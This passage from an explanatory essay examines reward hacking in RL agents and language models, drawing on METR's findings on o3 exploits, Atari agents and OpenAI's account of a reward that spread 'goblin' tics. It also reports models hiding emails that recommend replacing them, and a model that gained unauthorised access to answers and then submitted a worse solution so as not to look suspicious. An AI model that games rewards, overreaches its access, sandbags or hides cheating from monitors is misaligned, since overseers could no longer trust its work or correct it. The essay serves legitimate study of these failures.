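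Ten answers about one plan are still a single case, and on some other tasks o3 reliably judged that its exploits were what the user wanted. A model may also judge a plan correctly when asked without having made that judgement while forming the plan. Rogero cites a finding from *Reward Hacking Benchmark* that models wrote out a rationale in 72 percent of their exploits, which suggests they often present an exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

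Even so, o3 knew the purpose of its task, unlike the boat, and did not act on that knowledge. Knowing the purpose helps only if training has also made the model act on it. METR suggests that its tests are probably more like the environments where models train for high scores than those where they train to follow instructions.

### A submarine that never comes up for air

Some odd behaviour is simply failure. In the Atari game Seaquest, the player controls a submarine that has to surface for air. Most of the networks that Chrabaszcz and colleagues evolved for this game used similar poor strategies. They sent the submarine to the bottom and fired left and right, occasionally hitting an enemy, until the oxygen ran out. After the longest training, two of the three networks averaged fewer than 1,300 points.

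In *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Conti, Madhavan and colleagues (2017) explain that surfacing means giving up points for a while but allows a much higher score later. They overcame this obstacle by selecting networks for novel behaviour as well as for points.

The submarine is stuck rather than hacking its reward, because it would have scored higher by surfacing. The goal "collect points" therefore explains the boat's behaviour but not the submarine's. Dennett warned that predictions from the intentional stance fail where a system's design has weaknesses.

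The distinction affects the choice of repair, because a better search can help the submarine without any change to the score but might only make the boat circle more efficiently.

The same agent can find a clever way to score and also plainly fail. In the game Alien, another of Chrabaszcz and colleagues' networks learned to pick up an item that made it invincible, then go to the place where enemies appear and collect points for killing them as they arrived. But it could not detect when the invincibility ran out.

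### What people do under targets

People exploit scores too. The contractors in Texarkana taught pupils the answers to test questions, and influencers on Instagram traded comments. We would call this cheating, but few of us would call it senseless, because we know why people want money or attention. We may not think to look for a similar purpose behind the behaviour of an unfamiliar machine.

People also usually care about more than one thing. METR paid the human testers of its tasks for high scores, yet it knows of only one case of a tester cheating the way models do. The comparison is imperfect because the testers had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, which METR occasionally saw.

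A person who cheats generally also has a reason to look normal. A teacher who teaches the answers to a test, for example, can still appear to be giving a lesson. The boat, however, received no extra reward for looking like it was racing.

People may also be less inclined to keep repeating one trick. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) compared college students with language-model agents in unfamiliar games. In games with a fixed layout, the average similarity between consecutive attempts was 0.54 for students and 0.66 for agents. After a worse attempt, students set a new personal best on the next one 33 percent of the time, and agents 22 percent. The student figures come from the three best players of each game, so they may not describe people in general.

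### How OpenAI's models came to mention goblins

In late 2025, ChatGPT began using goblins in metaphors when answering people who had not asked about them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward.

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so the company examined its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" in a few of the model's responses asked colleagues to include it. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent since the launch and "gremlin" by 52 percent, which did not seem especially alarming at the time.

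After a larger increase with GPT-5.4, OpenAI found that the goblins were concentrated in one optional personality, called Nerdy. It produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions. Per response, that is

(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

times as many as in the rest of ChatGPT. The instructions for Nerdy asked for playful language, which explained some of this.

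OpenAI then compared the model's outputs for the same tasks during reinforcement learning, with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2 percent of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score outputs with those words higher. OpenAI wanted a playful style, but the reward gave extra credit for one particular way of sounding playful.

Goblins also appeared outside Nerdy, where this reward did not apply. As mentions increased during training with the Nerdy instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI concludes that the habit spread from responses with the instructions to responses without them. Later training could then reinforce it, because developers reuse some of a model's outputs as training examples. A search of the examples used for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. OpenAI also identified raccoons, trolls,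 ogres and pigeons as verbal tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward that favoured creatures, and it filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, even though GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI added an instruction to its programming tool Codex to suppress mentions of goblins.

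OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks, which gives strong evidence that the reward was faulty. The evidence that the habit spread is weaker, because two rates that rise together could both have some other cause. OpenAI doesn't explain why the reward favoured creatures.

If OpenAI is right, the case fits Turner's account well. Mentioning a goblin in an ordinary answer earned nothing from the Nerdy reward, so we would not expect it from a model that wanted that reward. To explain it, we need to know what earlier training had reinforced.

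### Oddness as a warning sign

People noticed the goblins because they were strange. OpenAI's usual warning signs, such as a falling test result, had not revealed them. Similarly, anyone watching the boat could see a problem that its score would not have revealed. Strange behaviour is therefore a good reason to investigate, though the cause may be a plain failure, as with the submarine, or a good but unfamiliar strategy, like AlphaGo's Move 37.

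An exploit that looks normal is more dangerous than one that looks senseless. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had models sort a user's emails into those to read and those to ignore. In one version of the test, a colleague's email recommended replacing the user's assistant for Slack, a workplace messaging app, while in the other it recommended replacing the email assistant, which was the model's own role. Telling the user to ignore either email looks like an ordinary decision, so the exploit shows up only if the model does this more often when the email recommends replacing the email assistant.

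A program that passes its tests looks like it works, and a feed full of replies looks like one people enjoy. To check, somebody has to run the program on new inputs or ask users what they wanted to see.

Like odd behaviour, unusually high scores can be a sign of cheating, but METR found that they reveal only some of it. In one set of runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, inspecting the highest scores uncovered three cases, and having another model read the transcripts uncovered four. Only two cases were found by both methods.

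Odd behaviour is a less useful sign of reward hacking once a model has a reason to look normal. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

Developers can accidentally give a model a reason to hide its cheating if they penalise it whenever a monitor catches it. METR suggests using the monitor to find exploits and then fixing the scoring code instead, so that the exploits no longer earn reward and the model isn't trained to hide them.
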